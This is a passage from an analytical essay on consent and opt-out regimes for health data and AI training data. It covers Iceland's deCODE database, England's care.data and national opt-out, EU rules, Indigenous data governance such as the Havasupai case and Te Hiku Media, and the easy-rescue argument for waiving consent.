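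Finally, the database's defenders argued that studies of disease patterns routinely use medical records on presumed consent. Árnason answers that ordinary studies don't link those records to genes and family trees for a company's profit. *Iceland Inc* also argues that the database might serve deCODE more than the public, which would undermine the ethical case for presuming consent.

The American law professor Henry Greely pointed out that if, as the first defence assumes, asking people to opt in would greatly reduce participation, then the people who stay silent under opt-out can't all be willing. The organ-donor experiment suggests a partial answer, because willing people also fail to act. Greely's objection still shows that the government could not use silence as evidence of agreement, though it doesn't show that the silent majority objected.

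In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), a young woman asked the Icelandic Supreme Court to keep her dead father's records out of the database. The court held that she could not opt out on his behalf, but she could object in her own right because his records might reveal inherited traits that she shared. The judges ruled that the law did too little to stop someone identifying patients from details such as age, town, profession and disease. They did not find that transferring records without explicit consent was unconstitutional in itself.

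By the four conditions, refusing was fairly easy for a competent adult, but people knew too little about the scheme, and their silence could have had causes other than agreement. The scheme honoured refusals only in part, because people who objected late could not remove data already entered. deCODE never completed the database, but it did recruit volunteers for its genetic research. *Rare variants with large effects provide functional insights* reports that about 155,000 of 340,000 Icelanders took part, and that all the participants signed consent forms. Asking people for consent worked, although it recruited fewer than half the population over many years.

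### From care.data to England's national opt-out

England's care.data scheme, launched in 2013, was meant to copy patients' records from family doctors into a central database for research and planning. Stockdale, Cassell and Ford (2019), in *Giving something back*, describe the public outcry that led the health service to suspend the scheme and then close it in 2016. They mention poor communication and dislike of selling data to companies as possible causes. Their review of 20 British and Irish studies found that people were widely willing to share records for the common good but nearly always had reservations. They wanted to know why an organisation wanted the data and whether it could keep the data safe.

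The health service had sent leaflets to households in January 2014, but they did not name the scheme or include an opt-out form, and many people did not remember receiving one. About 700,000 patients did know about the scheme and asked the national data centre not to pass on their identifiable information. For a long time it did not act on their requests, because officials feared that applying the objections as recorded would also stop those patients from being invited to cancer screening.

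The national data opt-out replaced this arrangement in May 2018. It lets patients use a single setting, online or by phone, to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. The opt-out doesn't apply to anonymised data or to some uses, such as those the law requires.

In 2021 the health service announced another plan to collect family doctors' records. More than a million people registered a national opt-out that June, roughly doubling the total, and the government postponed the collection. The opt-out had existed for three years and had not become any easier to use, but newspapers and campaigns had now told people about the plan. Some of the new objectors may have been reacting to that plan rather than to data sharing in general, but many had probably not objected before because they didn't know there was anything to object to.

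### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space sets up a system for reusing health data across member states. From March 2029, hospitals, disease registries and biobanks must make data available to applicants who hold a permit from a public body. Genetic data follow in 2031. Member states can no longer require consent for these uses, although they may add safeguards for genetic data and biobanks. Patients can opt out, but the duty to share doesn't depend on treating their silence as consent.

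Article 71 lets people opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. The right has several limits:

- **Earlier permits.** An objection doesn't affect permits already issued. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so research could continue long after a patient objects.
- **Public-interest exceptions.** A member state may let public health bodies, or others doing public health work, use opted-out data for purposes such as monitoring disease or important research. They must show that they cannot get the data another way in time.
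- **Identifiability.** The opt-out applies only where the person can still be identified in the dataset, so it doesn't reach anonymised data.

The regulation expressly permits "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of health research. That research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care. A system that reads X-rays could therefore qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot seems to fall outside the rule. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or to deny someone insurance. A patient who objects after a developer has obtained a permit cannot withdraw their records from training under that permit.

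Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, offer non-binding advice on applying the right to opt out. They note that the regulation doesn't require anyone to notify patients individually. An opt-out in one country doesn't cover records held in another, so a person treated in Belgium and Hungary would have to object in both. They recommend training health workers to explain the choice and giving extra help to people with poor digital or health literacy.

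Under the rules, refusing should be easy, and new permits must honour refusals, with some exceptions. Whether people know they can refuse will depend on national publicity. The bodies that explain the opt-out also want complete datasets, and Misek and colleagues advise telling patients that widespread objections could introduce bias. That is relevant information, but it gives patients a reason not to object even if they don't approve of the research. The European Commission must evaluate how the opt-out works by March 2033.

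### Reserving copyright against AI training

European copyright law has a similar rule for text. A 2019 directive allows anyone, including a company, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. Rightholders can opt out by reserving this use, for example through "machine-readable means" for material online. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy to identify and respect rightholders' reservations.

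What counts as a reservation is still unclear. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compares the rules in five countries. German law requires a machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not specify a form. A German court suggested in 2024 that ordinary sentences might count as machine-readable, but in December 2025 an appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's highest civil court scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. The European Court of Justice also had a pending case on whether the exception covers training a language model at all.

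Naming particular crawlers in robots.txt may not be enough either. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. In Lawenda's study, 20% to 42% of the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, name only one operator's crawlers. The single robots.txt entry that Kelley proposed in October 2026 would save site owners from guessing which crawlers to name, at least with developers who support it.

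Few site owners opt out. Lawenda surveyed 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found opt-outs on between 0.70% and 3.82% of them. These figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which tends to miss sites that block its crawler.

The same study shows that these low rates are weak evidence of what owners want. On platforms and shop systems that refuse training by default, between 60% and 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% where owners must switch it on. The sites differ in other ways, and one large shop system had introduced its default only weeks earlier, so many owners had little time to notice it. Still, most owners in both groups probably never looked at the setting. If their silence expressed their wishes, shop owners on one system would overwhelmingly oppose training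 while almost all owners elsewhere accepted it.

Owners may also stay silent because they fear disappearing from AI search results. So this regime fails on the fourth condition and is weak on the first. Refusing is easy only for someone who controls a site and knows which signal the courts will accept. Unlike robots.txt alone, the AI Act gives developers a legal reason to honour refusals, but outsiders struggle to check whether they do because the training data are secret.

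### Legitimate interests and the right to object

Copyright law doesn't settle whether a company may process personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company can sometimes process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest". It must show that the processing is necessary for that interest and that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

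People can object to this kind of processing, but Misek and colleagues point out that the right is weaker than the opt-out for health data. Except in direct marketing, the person must give reasons relating to their own situation. The company can then refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's reasons. Someone who just dislikes AI might not have a strong enough reason.

In 2024, Meta relied on legitimate interests when it planned to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the European Union, intervened. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in *Opinion 28/2024* that legitimate interests could justify training in some cases, depending partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used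 this way. It suggested an unconditional opt-out as one way to reduce the effect on them.

Meta announced new plans in April 2025 and notified users through its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. It promised to honour every objection. In May a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an emergency ban, finding after a preliminary review that the training appeared lawful. The judges gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. In August a second German court rejected a Dutch foundation's request because the matter was not urgent. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the training was lawful.

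Meta informed people better than most AI opt-out schemes do, because it contacted account holders directly, but people without accounts who appear in a friend's public posts received no notice. The objection form was fairly easy to use, though it is hard for users to verify whether Meta has kept its promise. Silence is still poor evidence of agreement, since many people ignore routine notices from social networks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to name legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development, with an unconditional right to object. People would no longer need to give reasons for objecting, but silence would still not show whether they agreed.

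### Britain's changing plans

British copyright law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government planned to extend this to any purpose, with no way for rightholders to opt out, but dropped the plan after protests from the creative industries. Its preferred option in a December 2024 consultation was closer to the European Union's approach, with an opt-out for rightholders and more openness about training data.

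The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered the online survey, 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case, and about 3% supported the government's preferred option. Writers, artists and musicians had campaigned hard, so these figures don't measure general opinion. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

The government had said it would not introduce the proposed exception without tools that let rightholders refuse easily and check whether developers complied. Such tools could meet the second and third conditions. To meet the other two, the government would also have to reach people who don't think of themselves as rightholders, such as someone who once reviewed a product on a shopping site.

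## Letting communities decide

Opt-in and opt-out schemes both leave the decision to an individual or the copyright holder. Under community governance, a group decides through its own institutions how others may use data about it or made by its members. Supporters usually want each contributor to consent as well, but they think that for some data individual consent is not enough, however many people give it. Indigenous peoples have developed the idea furthest, first for health research and more recently for AI.

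### Why individual signatures may not be enough

A study can harm people who took no part in it. In 1979 researchers interviewed fewer than a hundred residents of Barrow, a mostly Iñupiat town in Alaska, about their drinking. After the researchers publicised the results, newspapers across the United States portrayed the whole town as overrun by alcoholism. Residents who had refused an interview suffered the same stigma as those who had agreed, an effect ethicists call group harm.

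Removing names from the data doesn't prevent harm to a group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a study can still stigmatise a group if the samples are still labelled with the group's name. Similarly, once an AI model can transcribe a minority language, the police could use it to monitor anyone who speaks that language, including people who never contributed a recording.

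Harm to a group can reach members who did not participate, so they have a stake in the decision, but an outside ethics board could protect their interests without giving the group a veto. Defenders of community governance doubt that outsiders will do this well. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 sets of guidelines, found that many mentioned protecting communities in general terms but included no instructions for researchers on how to do it.

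Language and inherited knowledge raise a different issue, because no single person made them. A Māori elder who records a family genealogy also discloses the ancestry of her cousins. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports the technologist Amber Craig's view that such information is a living treasure that people look after rather than own. If that is right, one guardian can't give it to a company without the others' consent.

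Common ownership doesn't by itself justify excluding outsiders, since a public park is common property and anyone may walk in it. Defenders of community control therefore also argue that open licences benefit some users more than others. An open licence offers the same terms to a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company, but Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, argues that only the company has the computers and capital to turn the data into a product quickly. Its product may then take the market before local developers can build their own.

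Some groups also claim authority over new research because researchers have wronged them before. A critic could answer that past wrongs call for compensation and stricter oversight, which don't require giving the group a veto. The claim is stronger for peoples who governed themselves long before the present state existed. The 2007 United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and genetic resources. On this view, their authority comes from self-government, and past abuse explains why they want to use it.

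### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe would probably not be interested, but she almost immediately prepared a grant application to study it. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which took the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe because there had been no trial.

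In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research on diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Over the next two years the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. The consent form covered more than the council had authorised, stating that the research would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that every donor signed the form, believing that the research would concern only diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* disputes that the researchers sought written consent.

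The diabetes work soon ended without finding a genetic link. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. In its lawsuit, the tribe later counted 23 papers and dissertations based on the samples, 15 of them on these other subjects, as Phoenix New Times reports in *Indian Givers*.

In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to a graduate student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. He gave her no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

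The tribe and 52 of its members brought separate lawsuits in early 2004. That March the tribe offered to settle for $50 million and the members for $10 million. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claims on behalf of its members but let it pursue its own. A state court then threw out both cases over defects in the letters announcing the claims, and the appeal court revived them in 2008. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that in April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining samples, and help the tribe build a clinic and a high school. Markow denied any wrongdoing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent had been valid.

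Much of what went wrong was a failure of individual consent. Schizophrenia arguably fits the wording of the consent form, but ancient migration isn't a disorder, so research on it fell outside even a generous reading. If the researchers had gone back to the donors and described each new study, they would have addressed many of the complaints.

Individual consent could not have settled the objection to the migration research. Havasupai tradition holds that the people originated in the Grand Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes this tradition as the basis of their sovereignty and their claim to be the Canyon's guardians. Even if all 200 donors had knowingly agreed to the study, its conclusions would also have affected the rest of the tribe.

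Critics can fairly object that a veto here lets a group shield a belief from evidence. But the tribe claimed control only over its members' blood, and scientists could still study migration using archaeology or other people's DNA.

### Rules that Indigenous peoples have written

First Nations in Canada had set out principles for governing their data before the Havasupai learned how researchers had used their blood. Major Canadian surveys in the 1990s left out people living on reserves, so First Nations organised their own health survey. That work led to OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation owns its information collectively, controls research about itself, can see the data wherever they are held, and should ideally have physical possession of them. Each nation decides how to apply the principles, so a researcher who wants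 data from several nations may need a separate agreement with each.

In 2010 an international team published the genomes of four Namibian men from the San peoples of southern Africa. The men had agreed individually, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and that parts of the paper were insulting. After this dispute, the South African San Council issued a code of research ethics in 2017 that asks researchers to submit proposals for its approval, share the benefits and report back before they publish. The code isn't law, and the council's main sanction is to refuse to work with a researcher again.

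The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply to Indigenous data everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles as a counterpart to an earlier set that encouraged scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but barely addressed who gains from the reuse. CARE has no membership and no committee to approve requests, so it works only where a university, archive or funder adopts it.

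In New Zealand, Māori data sovereignty rests partly on the country's founding treaty of 1840. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the treaty upholds Māori authority over their treasures, and that Māori organisations increasingly count data among them. A network called Te Mana Raraunga approved a charter in 2016. Its principles, which BIOSCI738's *Respectful Handling of Data* sets out for university students, call for free, prior and informed consent, with "less defined types of consent" to be "balanced by stronger governance arrangements". Defenders of broad consent similarly pair less specific consent with stronger governance, but here Māori do the governing. Kukutai notes that no New Zealand law recognises Māori data sovereignty or collective privacy.

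### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five tribes. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station and built up thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders who have since died. Transcribing these by hand was slow, so in 2018 it obtained funding to teach computers the language. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting speech recognition is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English.

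In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, any benefit from the data must go back to the people they came from. Te Hiku doesn't release the data openly because it believes that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology and that outsiders would gain instead. Trustees represent the five tribes, and staff judge requests for access by Māori custom.

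Te Hiku Media's terms differ between its products. Anyone can use Rongo, its pronunciation app, which processes recordings on the user's phone. Te Hiku Media receives a recording only if the user chooses to share it, and then becomes its guardian. It may use the recording to improve its speech models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation. Outside developers who want to use its language software must sign a binding agreement. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) adds discrimination and persecution.

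Te Hiku also accepts conditions from others. RNZ (2024), the national radio broadcaster, published terms for supplying it with old broadcasts. The terms ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond the agreement, and called for a check on how well Te Hiku's tools handled dialect.

This arrangement meets several conditions that AI developers' terms of service do not. The purpose is narrow, a known body reviews each request, and contributors can find out who is responsible. But the licence binds only the people who accept it. In 2023 Te Hiku's staff pointed out that OpenAI had trained Whisper, a speech model, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku could refuse to hand over its own archive but had no power over recordings that others had posted.

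Te Taka Keegan, a researcher at the University of Waikato, has taken a similar approach to a synthetic Māori voice. Telkom University reports that he withheld the model from public release and is asking three tribes the speaker affiliates with to become its guardians. The model can say anything in a dialect that thousands of people share, even though a voice more clearly belongs to one person than a language does.

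### Licences for African languages

African researchers have used licences to give local developers an advantage. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) lets users in developing countries use, change and share a dataset for free, as long as they pass on their versions under the same terms and within the developing world. Users elsewhere have greater obligations to share benefits. Tarkowski calls it "a single license applied to a single dataset", but *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, also uses it.

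*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that was tested on isiXhosa, a South African language with about 19 million speakers. Research use is free. Companies must request a commercial licence, and non-African companies must also pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if Africans hold the largest share of it. All proceeds must go towards recording more isiXhosa or other African languages.

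The first dataset contains 10 hours of speech by eight paid speakers. Training on it cut an existing model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, so even a small collection had some value to a developer. Rajab and colleagues also project that licence fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year. Their stated assumptions are that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that revenue would pay for less than two extra hours in that year, so the projection must depend on something else as well.

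The Esethu licence gives most decisions to the people who built the dataset. They remain its stewards, and the published terms give isiXhosa speakers no vote on who may buy a licence. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Ghanaian languages, in which a project run mainly by a core group of volunteers approves commercial requests case by case. These licences may return money to a community, but they are full community governance only if speakers can choose or remove the people who decide.

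Restrictions can also disadvantage speakers, because a company that faces a fee and an uncertain approval may not support their language. *Swivuriso* (2025) releases a South African speech dataset under an ordinary open licence to promote access, but acknowledges that such licences can undermine community ownership.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

People who share no ancestry or language can also pool their data. In a data trust, they place rights over the data with trustees, who must manage those rights in the contributors' interests. For a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst trained AI models on recordings by 15 British choirs. The gallery set up an experimental data trust to give the singers a collective say in how their recordings are used later.

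In a data cooperative, the contributors are members and elect the managers. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data founded in 2015, lets people open an account and join. Each member has one vote at its meetings. An ethics council reviews research projects, and each account holder then chooses which approved projects may use their data. The cooperative can reject a project for everyone, but it can't share the data of a member who objects.

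A cooperative of writers could work the same way and would have some bargaining power. One person's posts are too small a part of a corpus for a developer to miss, but a hundred thousand novelists could withhold something valuable. But a cooperative can only bargain over text that developers can't get elsewhere, so it would do better with unpublished archives and future work than with posts that crawlers copied years ago.

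### When a member and the group disagree

Suppose a Havasupai woman whose son has schizophrenia wants scientists to study her blood, and the tribal council refuses. Community governance seems to give the council control over her body. Many liberals would find that unacceptable, since they value group rights mainly because they protect the group's members.

One reply is that she shares genes with her relatives, and that a paper about "the Havasupai" would concern all of them. The council could address much of that worry by refusing to let researchers recruit on the reservation or name the tribe, while leaving her free to give blood to a national study as a private individual. The group would still face some risk if anyone could work out where she came from.

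The same distinction helps with text and speech. A tribe has a good claim to refuse access to its archive, or to ceremonial knowledge that a member received on condition of secrecy. It has a much weaker claim to stop a member from offering her own blog for training just because it is in Māori. Everyone learns their language from others, so a rule that let the group refuse on that basis would give it control over ordinary speech.

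The reverse case, in which the group agrees and a member refuses, is easier in principle. Most of these schemes require the member's permission as well as the group's. Te Hiku takes nothing from a phone unless the user shares it, and MIDATA leaves the final choice to the account holder. Iceland's government respected this distinction less when its supporters cited "community consent" instead of asking patients. The drawback of requiring both permissions is that either side can block a use the other wants.

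Consent is harder to establish for old recordings, since the speakers may have died before anyone thought of speech recognition. Te Hiku considers each speaker's ancestry and relationships when deciding how their recordings may be used. This is a thoughtful but uncertain way to judge what the speaker would have wanted.

### Groups with no one to speak for them

More than a billion people speak English, and no council could accept or refuse AI training on their behalf. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000), Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that a community's protections should depend on what kind of community it is, and that only one with a legitimate political authority can give or withhold consent. Researchers can still consult looser groups, such as people with the same disease, but nobody can refuse on behalf of the whole group.

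By that test, the Havasupai can consent as a group, but English speakers can't. IsiXhosa speakers are more like English speakers in this respect than the licences imply, since no single body governs them and 11 million of the 19 million learned isiXhosa as a second language.

Users of an online forum fall somewhere in between. They often have moderators, written rules and a sense of belonging, but the company that runs the site holds the power. In June 2023, thousands of Reddit's forums closed temporarily to protest new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit warned moderators who kept their forums closed that it could replace them. In February 2024, it announced that Google would pay to train on its users' posts. The users had no vote on the deal.

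Defenders can reply that a group without an institution to make these decisions can create one. First Nations had to build the organisation that now looks after their survey data, and a forum could elect a board or hold a poll before it licensed anything. This would work for future posts, but it is doubtful whether today's active members could bind people who left in 2012, many of whom nobody can now contact.

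The bioethicist Eric Juengst raised a deeper objection in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). Populations that share genes rarely match communities that have leaders, so if a group refuses a study, scientists may still reach the same conclusions by studying its relatives elsewhere. Similarly, a tribe can withhold its archive, but a model will still learn about the tribe from what outsiders have written. Whether a group that refuses should be represented in some other way remains an open question. A veto therefore gives a group only partial control, but it is still useful because the group can keep its recordings out of products it opposes.

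### Leaders who do not represent their members

A recognised body may still speak for the wrong people. The San Council that issued the research code is South African, but the four men in the genome study lived in Namibia. In New Zealand, some Māori scholars argue that the debate has focused on tribes and neglected the smaller kinship groups that tie people to their land. Te Hiku answers to five tribes of the Far North, but 84% of their members live elsewhere. It has tried to reach them by putting its archive online, which is easier than giving them an equal part in meetings held hundreds of miles away.

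Leaders may also have interests of their own. A council short of money could sell access to recordings that most members want to keep private, or a few conservative elders could refuse a tool that younger people need to learn the language. Women and members who disagree with the leadership may have little say in either decision.

The usual reply is that every government represents its people imperfectly, but this doesn't entitle a foreign company to ignore its laws. That argument gives much less support to a self-appointed group of curators, however well-meaning, than to a body that its members can vote out. Groups that members can't vote out would need other safeguards, such as published decisions, a right of appeal and licences that expire unless the members renew them. Expiry dates are particularly useful for AI because a council may approve the use of recordings for a transcription tool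 one year and find the next that the same recordings can be used to clone its members' voices. As with other withdrawals, though, letting a licence expire would do little about models that a developer had already trained and released.

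## Using data without consent for public benefit

Individuals and communities who control their data can refuse to share it. Some ethicists think nobody should be able to refuse for certain kinds of research, because taking part is only a small burden on each person and the results could save lives.

### The duty of easy rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply this "duty of easy rescue" to medical records:

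1. If helping costs a person little and benefits others greatly, the person ought to help.
2. If many people can each contribute at little cost, and their contributions together do great good, each of them ought to contribute.
3. Most research on existing health records costs each patient very little and can greatly benefit others.
4. So patients ought to let researchers use their records.
5. Where asking for consent would seriously weaken such research, researchers may therefore go ahead without asking.

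The argument needs its second step because a single record isn't enough to save anyone. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare research using records to a scheme in which everyone sends a few millilitres of blood by post, and together these small donations end a blood shortage.

To support the third step, they estimate the risk of a privacy breach. American healthcare providers reported breaches of about 69,000 records a year, or 0.02% of the population, while road accidents injured about 0.7%. They call the estimate very rough, and it leaves out the data-management firms responsible for most breaches because those firms don't carry out health research. Including them raises the figure to about 0.3%. The estimate is also out of date, since a single cyberattack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, exposed the data of about 190 million people. But they are still right that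 hospitals keep records whether or not researchers use them, so a patient who refuses to take part in research remains exposed to most of the risk.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is harder to defend. Someone may have a duty to give to charity, but a charity can't take the money from her bank account. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that societies already impose small burdens for the common good, such as taxes, jury service and, in some countries, childhood vaccination. However, legislatures impose those burdens, whereas a research committee would impose this one.

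Their scheme grades research by risk. Every project must first promise significant public value and show that public or existing research data won't do.

| Risk to patients | Whether researchers need consent |
|---|---|
| The data are clearly not sensitive, such as height | No |
| The risk is minimal, or security measures can make it so | No |
| The risk is more than minimal, and researchers can practicably ask | Normally yes |
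| The risk is more than minimal, and asking is impracticable | No, if the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm |
| Grievous harm is a significant possibility | The research should not proceed, except in an overriding emergency |

Ethics committees would approve minimal-risk studies by default, and a national authority would handle the difficult cases. Anyone harmed by a breach could claim compensation from public funds without proving fault. The scheme also depends on telling the public about the research, which England's care.data programme failed to do.

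### Ploug's objections

Thomas Ploug, who helped devise meta consent, rejects the argument in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020). He first objects to its account of the duty to rescue. He says rescue means preventing harm, whereas the argument's first step covers any large benefit. That step would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, if the toy was cheap and the child would love it.

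Even a duty to prevent harm doesn't specifically require people to let researchers use their records. Many studies find nothing new, and some good findings never reach patients. A person who wants to help could give blood or donate to famine relief instead. Ploug concludes that helping strangers is an *imperfect* duty, meaning we must help to some extent but may choose how. The passer-by at the pond has no such choice if nobody else is there to save the child.

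Taxation also limits people's choice about how to help. Ploug replies that money is impersonal and its effects are hard to trace, whereas a health record reveals something about a particular person and contributes directly to a result. The point about privacy is sound, but the one about tracing effects is weaker for very large studies, where one record among millions makes about as much difference as one person's taxes.

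Ploug's second objection is that Porsdam Mann and colleagues count too few harms. In the studies he cites, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of privacy worries, which can lead to worse treatment. Research can also add to stigma without any breach of privacy. One study found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 a year more than the average person, and Ploug fears that such findings encourage hostility towards them. The benefits of research are also shared unequally. Of 1,556 drugs approved between 1975 and 2004, only ten were for the most neglected tropical diseases.

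Individual consent would do little to prevent some of these harms. A woman who keeps her record out of an obesity study will still suffer any stigma the study causes, although she can avoid contributing to it.

The risk of losing people's trust is a better reason to ask for their consent, because mistrust can also make the data less complete. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 60,000 additional opt-outs in four months, which the minister blamed on mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS's data platform. These patients were reacting to a contractor rather than to a waiver of consent, but their opt-outs still reduce the data available for research.

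Ploug argues that an ethics committee cannot weigh risks and benefits on a patient's behalf. It can estimate the chance of a leak, but it doesn't know whether a patient cares most about privacy, curing a disease or who profits from the cure. Ploug would keep committees to catch dangers that patients miss, but would not let them waive consent.

Ploug uses "consent" to mean only that a person has adequate information, faces no undue influence and can choose whether to take part. A well-publicised opt-out might meet that standard. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether people who object can opt out, rather than whether everyone must sign a form.

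### Solidarity, public health and the existing rules

Other defenders of waivers appeal to what members of a community owe one another. Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx describe solidarity as a willingness to accept burdens to help others whom we recognise as similar to ourselves in some relevant way. Patients in a public health service benefit from treatments that earlier patients' records helped to improve, and by sharing their own records they help improve treatment for others. Prainsack and other researchers later developed "data solidarity", a proposal to make publicly valuable uses easier, help people who suffer harm, and return some commercial profits to the public. This defence can apply even when a study rescues no one, but only in a community whose members share the benefits as well as the burdens.

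A third defence comes from public health. British doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities, with the patient's name and address, because an outbreak threatens everyone. Angela Ballantyne argues that research ethics focuses too much on individual control and that a public-health approach would give more attention to collective interests, power and justice. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) also summarises an argument by Ballantyne and Owen Schaefer that a moral duty to take part in research can justify using public-sector health data without consent, even when researchers could practicably ask for it.

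The 2016 international guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences let an ethics committee waive consent only if the research has important social value, poses no more than minimal risk, and would be impracticable without the waiver. American federal rules also require that the waiver not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.

Laurijssen and colleagues reviewed 42 articles and found that "impracticable" could mean that asking for consent would demand too much of researchers, make the results invalid, harm the participant or be meaningless to the participant. They accept that asking is impracticable when researchers cannot trace people or when asking would hurt those people. If asking is merely hard work, they think researchers have a responsibility to build a system that makes it possible. By that standard, an AI company could hardly claim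 that emailing its own users was impracticable, but it could claim that asking someone who posted under a pseudonym in 2009 was.

Ethics boards have already waived the consent requirement for training generative AI. One did so for *TWICE* (2026), a model trained on records from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham to simulate how intensive-care patients respond to treatment.

### Foresight

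Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a much larger model, Foresight, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next token. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events, including diagnoses, hospital admissions and vaccinations, between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

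The researchers defended the project on the grounds that it covered everyone. In *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, lead researcher Chris Tomlinson argues that a model meant to help patients with every condition must be trained on data about every condition. Smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. The records and the model also stayed inside the health service's secure computer system, and the companies that supplied the computing power could see neither. But according to ZME Science, patients could opt out only in part, and nobody could remove a record once the model had learned from it.

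Foresight was stopped by a dispute over its purpose. NHS England had collected data from family doctors for Covid research only. The project was officially limited to Covid-related questions, but it was also promoted as able to predict heart attacks and other new diagnoses. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known the data was being used to train an AI model. The committee asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator.

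NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. It replied that a data-sharing agreement covered the work and that an advisory group for family doctors had reviewed the agreement. In a statement published by RCGP (2025), the college's chair said patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". Patients had not given individual permission for the Covid research either, but they had been given a promise about what the data was for.

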